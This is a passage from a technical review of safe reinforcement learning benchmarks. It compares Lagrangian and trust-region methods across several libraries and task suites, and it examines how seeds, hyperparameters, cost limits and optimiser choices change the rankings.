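The velocity tasks were again much easier. On navigation tasks, the Lagrangian methods complied most often, but all seven methods did badly, producing only eight compliant results out of 56 between them.

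Only two of those eight compliant results, those of TRPO-Lag and PCPO on PointGoal1, beat the reward of an agent that follows the unconstrained TRPO policy in as many episodes as the cost limit allows and stands still in the rest. This assumes that an idle robot earns no reward and incurs no cost. On CarGoal2, for example, unconstrained TRPO earned a reward of 32.2 at a cost of 190.7, so following it in 13% of episodes would give an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 4.2. PPO-Lag, the only one of the seven methods to comply on that task, earned 1.6.

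TRPO-Lag does much better if costs up to 10% over the limit count as safe. It then beats the mixture on four navigation tasks (PointGoal1, CarGoal1, PointGoal2 and PointButton2), while PCPO still beats it on one and the other five methods on none. TRPO-Lag also clearly outperformed CPO, which has the same backbone. TRPO-Lag's cost was lower on seven of the eight navigation tasks, though by only 0.3 on CarButton1, and its reward was higher on five. CPO did not beat TRPO-Lag on both cost and reward on any of the eight.

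P3O did worst. It exceeded the limit on every navigation task, and its reward there was never above 1.6. The good results in the P3O paper came from Circle and Gather, two tasks that OmniSafe's table does not include for these methods.

### Agreement with SafePO

In both OmniSafe and SafePO, PPO-Lag complied on more navigation tasks than any other method above, and CUP had some very large violations. In both, CPO, PCPO and CUP complied on all six velocity tasks, while PPO-Lag and FOCOPS went over the limit on Swimmer and TRPO-Lag did so on Humanoid. On PointGoal1, the two libraries' average costs differ by at most a tenth of the limit for five of the six methods that both report. The exception is PPO-Lag, whose cost was 1.50 times the limit in SafePO and 1.03 times in OmniSafe.

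CPO and TRPO-Lag performed about equally on navigation tasks in SafePO, but not in OmniSafe. The method with the lowest average navigation cost was PPO-Lag in SafePO and TRPO-Lag in OmniSafe. However, the two sets of tasks overlap only partly.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate groups, because at least eight of the OmniSafe paper's ten authors also wrote the Safety-Gymnasium paper, and the training settings were the same. TRPO-Lag's average cost on Humanoid is 59.85 in one table and 59.56 in the other, which is surprisingly close given that OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 117. One failed run in five, with a cost near 294 while the other four stayed near 1, would produce both the average and the standard deviation.

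OmniSafe's standard deviations also show how uncertain PPO-Lag's compliance is. On all eight navigation tasks, the standard deviation of its cost was larger than the mean. On CarGoal1, for example, the mean cost was 21.7 and the standard deviation was 32.1. If that is the spread over five runs, the standard error is about 14, so the true mean could easily be above 25. The standard deviation also exceeded the mean on every navigation task for FOCOPS and P3O, but on none for TRPO-Lag, CPO and PCPO. This fits SafePO's finding that second-order methods have smoother violations.

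OmniSafe also includes versions of PPO and TRPO that end an episode once its cost reaches the limit. Both kept costs within the limit on all 14 tasks. On the six hardest navigation tasks (both level 2 Goal tasks and all four Button tasks), both earned more reward than any of the seven methods in the tables. Their costs are often exactly 25.00. In a footnote to the OmniSafe paper, Ji and colleagues attribute this to the stopping rule. Such a rule guarantees compliance only where a robot can safely stop mid-task.

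### FSRL's claim about CPO

FSRL's developers blame CPO's failures on its implementation and settings. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) independently supports this view. It introduced 16 tasks in a different physics simulator, PyBullet. Four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant) each attempt four tasks. Circle and Gather resemble the tasks of the same names in the CPO paper, Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal, and Run rewards running between two boundaries under a speed limit. Gronauer compared CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lag and PDO (primal-dual optimisation), which also keeps a running multiplier. Gronauer tested each method on every task with nine combinations of settings and four seeds per combination, and reported the best combination.

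| Method | Compliant (of 16) | Average return, as a share of TRPO's |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 13 | 0.48 |
| PDO | 12 | 0.43 |
| CPO | 13 | 0.35 |
| PCPO | 14 | 0.34 |

CPO stayed within the cost limit as often as TRPO-Lag, and its three violations were 2%, 5% and 21% over the limit. It did much worse in the 2019 Safety Gym study. Gronauer attributes the improvement to gradually removing the randomness from the agent's actions during training, and did not use CPO's learned safety margin. FSRL's developers therefore seem to be right that CPO can control cost when implemented well.

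CPO's return, however, was lower than TRPO-Lag's on 12 of the 16 tasks. On Circle with the ant, for example, CPO earned 33% of TRPO's return and TRPO-Lag earned 74%, and both stayed within the cost limit. Gronauer counts TRPO-Lag as the best constrained method on ten tasks, although two of those are ties at the two decimal places reported. TRPO-Lag did worst on Gather, where rewards and costs are rare. It exceeded the limit there by 9% with the ball and 35% with the car, while the other three methods stayed within it with all four robots. Its largest violation was on Run with the drone, at 1.6 times the limit, where only CPO complied.

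### GUARD and a limit of zero

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, used a much stricter cost limit of zero. Their suite includes robot arms, drones and legged robots, which pursue goals, push a ball, chase moving targets or defend an area. They report results for 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard, with two seeds for each. All their algorithms use the TRPO backbone.

TRPO-Lag had a lower final cost than CPO in 39 of the 45 combinations, and CPO had a higher final reward in 43. In the Goal task with the ant robot and eight fixed hazards, TRPO had a reward of 59.4 and a cost of 8.0. CPO's results were almost identical, at 60.2 and 8.1, while TRPO-Lag had a reward of 35.0 and a cost of 2.8. Zhao and colleagues point out that Ray and colleagues saw the same contrast on Safety Gym.

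Neither method got its average cost down to zero in any combination, so a rule that ranks compliant policies first cannot separate them. The limit also affects the two methods differently. With d = 0, the plain multiplier update becomes

new λ = λ + η J_C,

and since cost is never negative, the multiplier can never fall. TRPO-Lag therefore puts more and more weight on cost throughout training, even when the agent is already very cautious. This may explain much of its low cost and low reward. GUARD is better evidence about demands for zero violations than about the usual limit of 25.

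### CRAX's tasks and methods

*CRAX*, from June 2026, is the largest of these comparisons in training steps and seeds. It runs the physics simulation on a graphics processor and, at its peak, completes 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. The main evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and the researchers estimate it would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

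The evaluation uses eight tasks:

- in Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, a simple robot moves among hazards or within boundaries;
- in Reacher Reach, a two-joint arm reaches for a target without crossing hazards;
- in Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit;
- in Humanoid Height, it moves forward under a low ceiling;
- in Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot has to step between hazards;
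- in Spider Lift, a six-legged robot walks while keeping two, three or four feet off the ground, depending on the level.

Each task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 tests. Point Goal and Point Push are deliberately harder than the Safety-Gymnasium tasks they come from, so scores on them are not comparable with SafePO's or OmniSafe's.

The seven safe methods are PPO-Lag, the PID Lagrangian, FOCOPS, P3O, Sauté, PPO with a fixed penalty for cost, and CRPO. CRPO has no multiplier and instead takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost otherwise. Unconstrained PPO serves as a reference. The researchers did not test CPO, PCPO, CUP or TRPO-Lag, so the results don't show how CPO compares with the Lagrangian methods, and they don't include the Lagrangian method that did best in OmniSafe.

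Every run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as most runs in SafePO. Each method had ten seeds per test and a cost limit of 25, and scores are averages over 128 evaluation episodes. Episodes last from 200 steps in Reacher Reach to 2,000 in tasks such as Point Push, so the limit allows ten times as much cost per step in Reacher Reach as in Point Push.

### No overall winner in CRAX

In the next table, a method wins a test if it has the highest reward among the safe methods. The researchers count a cost below 25 as safe. The columns with a 10% tolerance use the researchers' full results but count any cost up to 27.5 as safe.

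| Method | Safe (of 24) | Safe with 10% tolerance | Wins | Wins with 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 23 (96%) | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 20 (83%) | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 19 (79%) | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 (71%) | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| CRPO | 14 (58%) | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 (50%) | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 (25%) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | 3 (12%) | 3 | 2 | 2 |

PPO-Lag met the cost limit most reliably but was one of the methods least likely to earn the highest reward. Its lead in safety mostly disappears if costs slightly over the limit are allowed. Its only violation was a cost of 25.3, the PID Lagrangian's five violations were costs between 25.2 and 26.5, and five of P3O's seven were at most 10% over the limit.

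Its shortfall in reward is harder to dismiss, because PPO-Lag earned less than half as much as the winner on ten of the 24 tests. One of these is Spider Lift at level 3, where no safe agent earned more than 0.1, but the other nine are real differences. Excessive caution explains only some of them. On Point Push at level 3, PPO-Lag earned 5.8 at a cost of 24.9, almost its whole allowance, while FOCOPS earned 40.8 at a cost of 24.3. PPO-Lag had learned a worse policy there, though changing one ordinary PPO setting lifted it above FOCOPS on level 1 of the same task.

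The strengths of the leading methods are also very uneven, as these results (reward and cost) show:

| Test | PPO-Lag | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push, level 1 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Reacher Reach, level 3 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 47.5 / 20.8 | 125.4 / 24.2 |
| Humanoid Velocity, level 1 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Walker Pathway, level 1 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 9,137 / 16.2 | 877 / 6.2 |
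| Spider Lift, level 2 | 4.9 / 8.8 | 13.6 / 14.5 | 0.1 / 1.0 |

All six of FOCOPS's wins came from the 12 navigation and reaching tests, and seven of P3O's eight wins came from the 12 walking and running tests. In a direct comparison with PPO-Lag, FOCOPS earned more reward on ten of the navigation and reaching tests. PPO-Lag earned more on 11 of the walking and running tests, and the two tied on the other one.

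FOCOPS's results reverse those in its own paper, where it far outscored PPO-Lag on a Humanoid speed-limit task. P3O's position changed just as much between libraries, from the worst of seven methods in OmniSafe to the most wins in CRAX. A method's rank in one library is therefore a poor guide to its rank in another. The tasks, code and length of training all differ, so it is not possible to tell from these results which of them caused the reversals.

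Some of the wins are weak evidence of constraint handling. Unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit on three tests: Walker Pathway at levels 1 and 2 and Humanoid Height at level 1. P3O won one of these tests, and another of its wins was the reward of 0.1 on Spider Lift. The Point Goal scores at levels 2 and 3 also have an unexplained split. At level 2, PPO earned 30.0, but Sauté, P3O and FOCOPS earned between 61.3 and 73.3. A constrained agent should not double the reward of a well-trained unconstrained one. FOCOPS would still win at level 2 and P3O at level 3 even if their scores were halved, but the margins are doubtful.

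P3O's success is also weaker evidence against Lagrangian methods than its name suggests. The original P3O either fixed its penalty factor κ or raised it on a schedule, but the settings for CRAX's version include factors for both increasing κ (1.1) and decreasing it (0.9). A penalty that can rise and fall during training works much like a Lagrange multiplier, and FOCOPS also updates a multiplier as it trains. CRAX therefore gives much more reason to doubt PPO-Lag's particular update and settings than to doubt adjusting a weight on cost during training.

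### Cost during training in CRAX

For four of the methods, CRAX also measures cumulative violation on the eight level 1 tests. This is the average over training of

max(0, J_C − d) / d.

A value of 0.5 means the excess cost averaged half the limit, or 12.5. P3O had the highest violation of the four on every test except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its excess cost averaged more than the limit, although its final policy stayed within it.

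P3O also learned fastest, as measured by the average reward during training divided by the best final reward on the test. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for the PID Lagrangian. Faster learning might justify P3O's extra violations in simulation, but probably not on a real robot. Of the two Lagrangian methods, the PID version had the smaller violation on every test where either exceeded the limit. This supports the main claim of Stooke and colleagues on new tasks and in new code.

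### How many seeds a comparison needs

CRAX is fast enough that the researchers could measure how much luck affects these rankings. They trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each level 1 test, then calculated how the 95% confidence interval around the average final score narrowed as they added seeds. The figures below give half the interval's width as a percentage of the score, averaged over algorithms, tests, and both reward and cost.

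| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The interval narrows so quickly at first because two runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. The usual formula, based on Student's t distribution, multiplies the standard deviation between seeds by 9.0 for two seeds, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.5 for 20. Adding seeds beyond five narrowed the interval only slightly on most tests, and the researchers chose ten for their main results.

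The averages cover tests with very different interval widths. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where some runs fail to learn a useful policy. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A study with only those three runs would have underestimated the spread, and its own data would not have revealed the error.

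For a typical test, a half-width of 40% with three seeds implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 16% of the average. Two methods with that much variation would have to differ by more than a third of their average score before a standard test could distinguish them. If cost varies to the same degree, a measured average cost of 25 would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 15 to 35, so three seeds are often too few to tell whether a policy is compliant.

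This is a serious problem for studies that rank methods on one or two tasks, such as the CUP paper's three-seed results on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. It matters less when a difference is very large or recurs on many tasks. The 2019 Safety Gym study also used only three seeds, but luck alone is very unlikely to produce a gap in violations as large as the one between CPO and the Lagrangian methods. GUARD used only two seeds, so most of its individual scores are very uncertain. But if TRPO-Lag and CPO were equally likely to have the lower cost on each of 45 independent tests, the probability of a given method having the lower cost on at least 39 would be less than one in a million. The tests share robots and hazards, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

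The wins reported in CRAX need the same caution, even with ten seeds. In ten of the 24 tests, the winner earned less than 10% more reward than the next safe method. PPO-Lag won twice, each time by about 1% over the PID Lagrangian. On Spider Lift at level 1, P3O beat PPO-Lag by 7%, but the typical half-width on that test was about 30%. FOCOPS's wins on Point Push are much more secure, since it earned more than twice as much reward as the next safe method at every level.

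## How tuning, cost limits and code change the results

FOCOPS's large lead on Point Push in *CRAX* is unlikely to be due to chance, but it disappears when PPO-Lag is trained with different settings. Other published rankings could also depend on training settings, the cost limit or details of the code. Several studies have varied these while keeping the algorithm the same, and some of these changes affected results more than switching algorithms did.

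### Ordinary PPO settings

The CRAX researchers changed one setting at a time on level 1 of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, with three seeds for each value. In the first set of runs, each 300 million steps long, they varied settings unrelated to safety, such as the learning rate. In the second set, each 500 million steps long, they varied the settings that control how each algorithm responds to cost.

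The largest effects came from PPO's clip range, ε. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one, and its objective gives no credit for moving that ratio beyond 1 ± ε. A clip range of 0.3 therefore lets the probability of a good action rise by about 30% per round before the incentive stops, and a range of 0.1 by about 10%. CRAX uses 0.3, which it took from Brax, a library with defaults tuned for unconstrained walking and running. The entropy bonus, which pays the agent for keeping its actions varied, also had a large effect. The table gives reward and cost on Point Push:

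| Algorithm | Defaults | Clip range 0.2 | Clip range 0.1 | No entropy bonus | Entropy bonus × 4 | Learning rate × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 / 24.6 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 | 4.7 / 24.6 | 70.1 / 25.0 | 51.4 / 25.1 |
| PID Lagrangian | 31.4 / 25.2 | 75.3 / 24.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 | 4.0 / 21.1 | 69.7 / 24.9 | 58.4 / 24.7 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 66.7 / 25.4 | 82.1 / 25.9 | 9.8 / 24.6 | 74.5 / 25.7 | 60.2 / 25.3 |
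| FOCOPS | 50.3 / 24.2 | – | – | 53.5 / 26.4 | 29.3 / 24.8 | 47.7 / 24.9 |

FOCOPS's win on this test depended on an unusually wide default clip range for the algorithms it was compared with. With the defaults, PPO-Lag got half as much reward as FOCOPS. With a clip range of 0.1, it got 61% more than FOCOPS, at almost the same cost. PPO-Lag would also have been well ahead with a clip range of 0.2, the value SafePO uses.

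FOCOPS has no clip range, so it received no equivalent adjustment in this comparison. Its closest setting is the penalty on moving away from the old policy. Reducing that penalty to a third of its default raised FOCOPS's reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in the second set of runs. With both algorithms at their best tested settings, PPO-Lag's lead shrinks to 14%. Point Push is so variable that, with only three seeds, a lead of that size could be noise.

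The settings that control the response to cost mattered much less for reward. PPO-Lag's reward on Point Goal stayed between 34.1 and 34.5 as its multiplier learning rate rose tenfold. On Point Push the reward ranged from 23.7 to 39.4, but some of that variation is probably luck. With unchanged settings, the PID Lagrangian scored 31.4 after 300 million steps in one set of three runs and only 20.8 after 500 million in another. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lag's reward varied between 40.6 and 56.8 with a tenfold change in the multiplier learning rate, and between 11.8 and 117.3 with changes to the entropy bonus.

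Cost, by contrast, changed little with either kind of setting on the two Point tasks. PPO-Lag, the PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the limit by more than 1.5 in only one configuration. The multiplier evidently kept cost near or below the limit under a wide range of settings, while reward depended on how well PPO learned the task. A researcher who carefully tunes the multiplier but not PPO's own settings can still end up with a weak baseline.

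The number of times PPO reuses each batch may also matter. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained two versions of PPO-Lag on a simulated racetrack. The version that made 40 passes over each batch finished with an average cost of 20.9, and the version that made 10 finished at 55.8. The paper's new method appeared less safe than the first version but safer than the second. The two versions also differed in their seeds and, very slightly, in their starting multipliers, and the first had only two runs and the second three. No agent completed any stage of the route, so neither result is evidence of skilful safe driving.

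### Return-cost frontiers

A cost limit of 25 can be easy to meet on one task and very restrictive on another. To measure this, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers on each of four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The multipliers were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They plotted the average return of these policies against their average cost to estimate the return-cost frontier, which is the highest return available at each level of cost.

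The study then compared three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task: the plain gradient update, a PID controller, and a fixed value chosen from the first set of results. With ten seeds throughout, the study took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

The slope of the frontier is the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. On PointCircle1, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so a limit of 10 reduces return much more than a limit of 30 does. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. Hopper's frontier is steep below 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300.

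The shape of the frontier also affects how hard it is to find a suitable multiplier. Under the plain objective J_R − λJ_C, the best policy is at the point where one more unit of cost adds λ units of return. If the frontier is R = 10√C, its slope is 5/√C, so a multiplier of 1 leads to a cost of 25 and a multiplier of 0.8 to a cost of 39. If the frontier is instead the straight line R = 0.3C, up to a cost of 100, any multiplier below 0.3 leads to a cost of 100 and any above 0.3 to a cost of zero, so no fixed value reliably gives 25. A multiplier that adjusts during training would have to hover around 0.3.

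Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, as Stooke and colleagues had suggested, so their multipliers do not measure the slope directly. Even with rescaling, no single multiplier worked for every task and cost limit. For a limit of 25, they chose a fixed multiplier of 0.73 on PointPush1 and 4.33 on PointButton1. For a limit of 10 on PointPush1, they chose 2.24.

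### Why neither update rule always won

The next table counts the tasks on which each way of setting the multiplier earned the highest return among compliant results:

| Tasks and limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID | None compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 10 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Navigation, 25 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Velocity, 25 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Velocity, 400 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On navigation tasks, the gradient update looks best when the cost limit is 10, and the PID controller looks best when it is 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute such changes to the varying slope of the frontier and conclude that the best update rule depends on the cost limit.

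Small violations of the cost limit explain part of the reversal. On PointPush1 with a limit of 10, the PID controller had a higher return than the gradient update (1.98 against 0.59), but it lost because its cost was 10.68, while the gradient update's was 8.88. If costs up to 10% over the limit count as compliant, the gradient update wins two navigation tasks and the PID controller wins one at a limit of 10. At a limit of 25, the gradient update wins one and the PID controller wins two. The comparison covers only four tasks, so this difference is weak evidence.

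The PID controller was probably also too slow. Its gains for the current and accumulated violation were both 0.0001, and it had no derivative term. At that gain, if the average cost stayed at 50 under a limit of 25, the accumulated-violation term would take 400 updates, or 8 million steps, to raise the multiplier by 1. SafePO's gain for accumulated violation is 100 times larger. On PointGoal1, the PID controller finished at a cost of 30.8 with a limit of 25 and at 27.5 with a limit of 10, so it barely reacted to a much stricter limit. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains. Their results show that these particular controllers suit different limits, but are weak evidence about PID control in general.

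The fixed multipliers are not a reliable upper bound either, because the researchers picked them from smoothed curves and the resulting policies often missed their target costs. On PointCircle1 with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier gave a cost of 4.75. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, the fixed multiplier and the PID controller each stayed within the limit on nine, and the gradient update did so on 12.

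Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every task at two or three cost limits, with at least one on a steep part of the task's frontier and one on a flatter part. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 50 and 150 for PointButton1. They do not recommend the customary limit of 25 for any of the eight tasks.

CRAX also tested PPO-Lag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to all three, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it to 35 increased it. This would happen if each additional unit of allowed cost added less reward than the one before. An algorithm that settles slightly below the limit would then lose little reward at a high limit and a lot at a low one, so its rank could change with the limit even if the margin stayed the same.

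### One algorithm, two results on PointGoal1

PPO-Lag did badly on PointGoal1 in the SafePO study. Spoor and colleagues ran the same algorithm on the same task with the same limit and got a return 83% higher:

| | SafePO study | Spoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 12.46 | 22.83 |
| Cost | 37.62 | 25.52 |
| Library | SafePO | OmniSafe |
| Training steps | 10 million | 35 million |
| Hidden layers | 2 of 64 units | 2 of 512 units |
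| Passes over each batch | 40 | 20 |
| Samples per gradient step | 64 | 1,024 |
| Starting multiplier | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Rescaled cost gradient | No | Yes |
| Final score | 10 evaluation runs | Last 5% of training |

The return of 22.83 is higher than that of any constrained method in the SafePO study, where the highest was CPO's 20.52. The two studies shared several settings, including the clip range, the discount factor, the number of steps per batch and the multiplier's nominal learning rate of 0.035. Their settings tables do not give library versions, so the software may also have changed.

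The library alone probably does not explain the higher return. OmniSafe's benchmark, which trained for 10 million steps, reported a return of 13.0 for PPO-Lag on this task, almost the same as SafePO's. Spoor and colleagues also used OmniSafe, so the improvement more likely came from something they changed, such as the longer training, the larger network or the rescaled gradient. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

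The difference in cost needs a separate explanation, because OmniSafe's benchmark already had a cost of 25.8 after 10 million steps. The SafePO figure of 37.62 could partly be due to chance, since it rests on ten evaluation runs and OmniSafe's results show that PPO-Lag's cost varies widely on navigation tasks. The average in the later study covers about 1,750 episodes for each of ten seeds, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.56. The standard error is therefore about 0.18, so the excess of 0.52 over the limit is probably real, although tiny. Under a strict rule, both versions of PPO-Lag fail on PointGoal1, even though one exceeds the limit by much more than the other.

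### The same algorithm in different libraries

Ji and colleagues checked SafePO by comparing its versions of four algorithms with other implementations on four navigation and six velocity tasks. The other implementations were Safety Starter Agents (OpenAI's 2019 code), RL-Safety-Algorithms (a library by Sven Gronauer) and the original FOCOPS code. Rewards are again fractions of PPO's reward, and costs are multiples of the cost limit.

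The three implementations differed most on the Humanoid velocity task. TRPO-Lag scored 0.72 with a cost of 2.38 in SafePO, 0.71 with a cost of 0.79 in RL-Safety-Algorithms, and 0.05 with a cost of 0.01 in Safety Starter Agents. The Safety Starter Agents version barely learned to move. The other two learned to run about equally fast, but only the RL-Safety-Algorithms version kept to the speed limit often enough to stay within the cost limit.

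CPO and PPO-Lag also scored only 0.05 and 0.07 on this task in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, so the failure was not specific to TRPO-Lag. The original FOCOPS code scored 0.73, about ten times as much as OpenAI's PPO-Lag, but within SafePO the two algorithms scored almost the same (0.71 and 0.72).

One possible cause of differences between implementations is observation normalisation, which rescales each sensor reading to a standard range. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* reports that normalising observations consistently improved results, whereas normalising rewards did not, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks. The definition of PPO-Lag includes neither, so two faithful implementations can differ on both.

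On the four navigation tasks (Goal and Button at level 1, with the Point and Car robots), the averages were:

| Algorithm | SafePO: reward / cost | Safety Starter Agents: reward / cost | Third implementation: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.44 / 1.52 | 0.70 / 2.79 | 0.18 / 2.46 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.44 / 1.09 | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.28 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.73 | – |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 / 1.25 | – | 0.71 / 3.44 |

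The third implementation is RL-Safety-Algorithms for CPO and TRPO-Lag, and the original code for FOCOPS.

These figures help explain why CPO violated the limit so much more in 2019 than in the SafePO study. CPO's average cost here was much higher with OpenAI's code than with SafePO's, so much of the improvement seems to come from the new code and not only from the altered robots. This supports the view of FSRL's developers that CPO depends heavily on its implementation.

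CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks in all three libraries. TRPO-Lag had a lower cost than CPO in all 12 comparisons and stayed within the limit in eight. This is some of the best evidence for a Lagrangian baseline, because the result holds in code written by three different groups. The evidence is only about cost, since CPO's reward was higher than TRPO-Lag's in some libraries and lower in others.

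No library was best for every algorithm and task. OpenAI's PPO-Lag stayed within the cost limit on all four navigation tasks and had a higher average reward than SafePO's version, which stayed within it on two. On the velocity tasks, SafePO's PPO-Lag averaged 55% of PPO's reward and OpenAI's averaged 30%. Ji and colleagues judge SafePO better than or comparable to the alternatives, based on average reward divided by average cost, but that ratio favours costs far below the limit and combines the navigation and velocity tasks.

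Independent implementations can also produce similar results. CRAX's developers trained their PPO-Lag and OmniSafe's on matching versions of the Ant velocity task, with ten seeds and 2 million steps. Both reached a reward of about 3,000 with costs oscillating around 25, although CRAX's version reached these levels in about half as many steps. OmniSafe's version would have looked much weaker if the comparison had stopped after 1 million steps.

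### How Adam limits the multiplier

The optimiser that updates the multiplier is another choice a paper may not mention. With Adam and SafePO's learning rate of 0.035, the first step is 0.035 however large the violation. The reason is in Adam's formula:

change in λ = η m / √v,

where m is a running average of the excess cost and v is a running average of its square, both with a correction for the short history at the start. On the first update, m is the excess itself and √v is its absolute size, so the ratio is 1 for any violation.

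Tetteh and Fleming's training records confirm this. In two of their runs on a driving simulator, the first violations were 45.45 and 150.40, and both raised λ by 0.035, from 0.001 to 0.036. Later steps can differ from 0.035 because the averages include earlier violations, but the largest change they recorded at this learning rate was below 0.046 per update.

The number of updates limits how large the Lagrange multiplier λ can grow. A run of 10 million steps in batches of 20,000 has 500 updates, so λ can reach about 17.5 if it rises every time. A run of 1 million steps with the same batch size has 50 updates, so λ can reach only about 1.75. OmniSafe's example script has a suggested batch size of 2,048 steps for the shorter run, which keeps the number of updates close to 500. If a researcher shortens training this much without reducing the batch size, then on a task that needs a large penalty,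 the baseline may fail only because λ cannot grow large enough.

Adam's memory can also delay the response to a new violation. Suppose a robot begins by hardly moving, so its cost stays at 0 under a limit of 25 and λ remains at zero. The running average m settles at −25. Then the robot learns to run and its cost jumps to 50. Under its usual settings, Adam keeps 90% of the old average at each update, so after n updates

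m = 25 − 50 × 0.9ⁿ.

This stays negative until the seventh update. Resetting λ to zero does not clear m, so the robot would run for six more batches, or 120,000 steps, with no penalty. The plain rule would have raised λ after the first batch.

The other average, v, covers a much longer window of roughly 1,000 updates, which is more than a typical training run contains. If cost is 100 over the limit for the first 20 updates and then stays 5 over, the 200th update raises λ by only about 0.006. Early violations can therefore make Adam slow to correct small ones later.

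Tuning the learning rate under Adam can also be confusing. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) tested an image classifier under a 50% limit on network density, the share of the network in use. The smallest learning rate, 0.00001, left density slightly over the limit. A rate of 0.00008 pushed it far below, and rates of 0.0008 and 0.001 brought it close to the limit again. Someone who tried only the first two rates would probably look for the best one between them, although much higher rates worked well. Reinforcement learning is noisier than image classification and may not show the same pattern, but trying only two or three rates is a weak test.

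Learning rates do not transfer between libraries either. CRAX's default for PPO-Lag is 3 and SafePO's is 0.035, but CRAX measures excess cost per step. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an excess of 25 is 0.025 per step, so a plain update at a rate of 3 raises λ by 0.075. A plain update on episodic cost at a rate of 0.035 would raise it by 0.875, nearly 12 times as much.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

Written as a formula, SafePO's combined advantage is

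A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

For a fixed λ, dividing by a positive number does not change which policy is best. It changes the size of the signal. Take an action that is better than average for reward, with A_R = 2, and worse than average for safety, with A_C = 1:

| λ | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 9 | −7 | −0.7 |
| 99 | −97 | −0.97 |

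Both versions discourage the action once λ exceeds 2. The signal grows in proportion to λ without the division but approaches −1 with it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the multiplier can become very large if the agent is slow to discover how to satisfy a constraint, and that the resulting policy updates destabilise learning. Its solution also makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1, but it extends to several constraints.

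Dividing by 1 + λ shrinks the weight on reward when the multiplier λ is large, to 0.1 at λ = 9 and 0.01 at λ = 99. An agent that has become safe then learns little about the task until λ falls, which can take many updates with Adam as the multiplier's optimizer.

The effect of the division also depends on the backbone. TRPO sets its step length from the trust region, so multiplying the whole signal by a constant doesn't change the proposed step. TRPO-Lag should therefore behave almost identically with and without the division. PPO usually trains its network with Adam, which compensates for gradual changes in scale but not sudden ones. Without the division, a multiplier of 9 can also make the combined advantage several times larger while an entropy bonus stays the same size, so the bonus loses most of its influence. In CRAX, changing the entropy bonus was enough to raise PPO-Lag's reward on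 Point Push from 25 to 70.

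## Whether papers reporting gains used weak Lagrangian baselines

In *CRAX*, changing one ordinary PPO setting tripled PPO-Lag's reward on Point Push, so a reported win over PPO-Lag may depend on how the researchers configured it. A baseline is untuned if the researchers ran it without searching for good settings, and weak if someone else got a clearly better result from the same algorithm on the same task with the same cost limit. Untuned baselines sometimes perform well, so a missing search only raises doubt about a reported gain, whereas a weak baseline is direct evidence that the gain is too large.

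### FOCOPS and CUP

The papers that introduced FOCOPS (2020) and CUP (2022) share several tasks with almost identical cost limits, and both used ten seeds. The Lagrangian scores in the FOCOPS paper can therefore serve as a check on the baselines in the CUP paper. Both teams were promoting a rival method, so neither had a motive to make Lagrangian methods look good. The table shows the highest return that a compliant Lagrangian baseline, either PPO-Lag or TRPO-Lag, earned in each paper:

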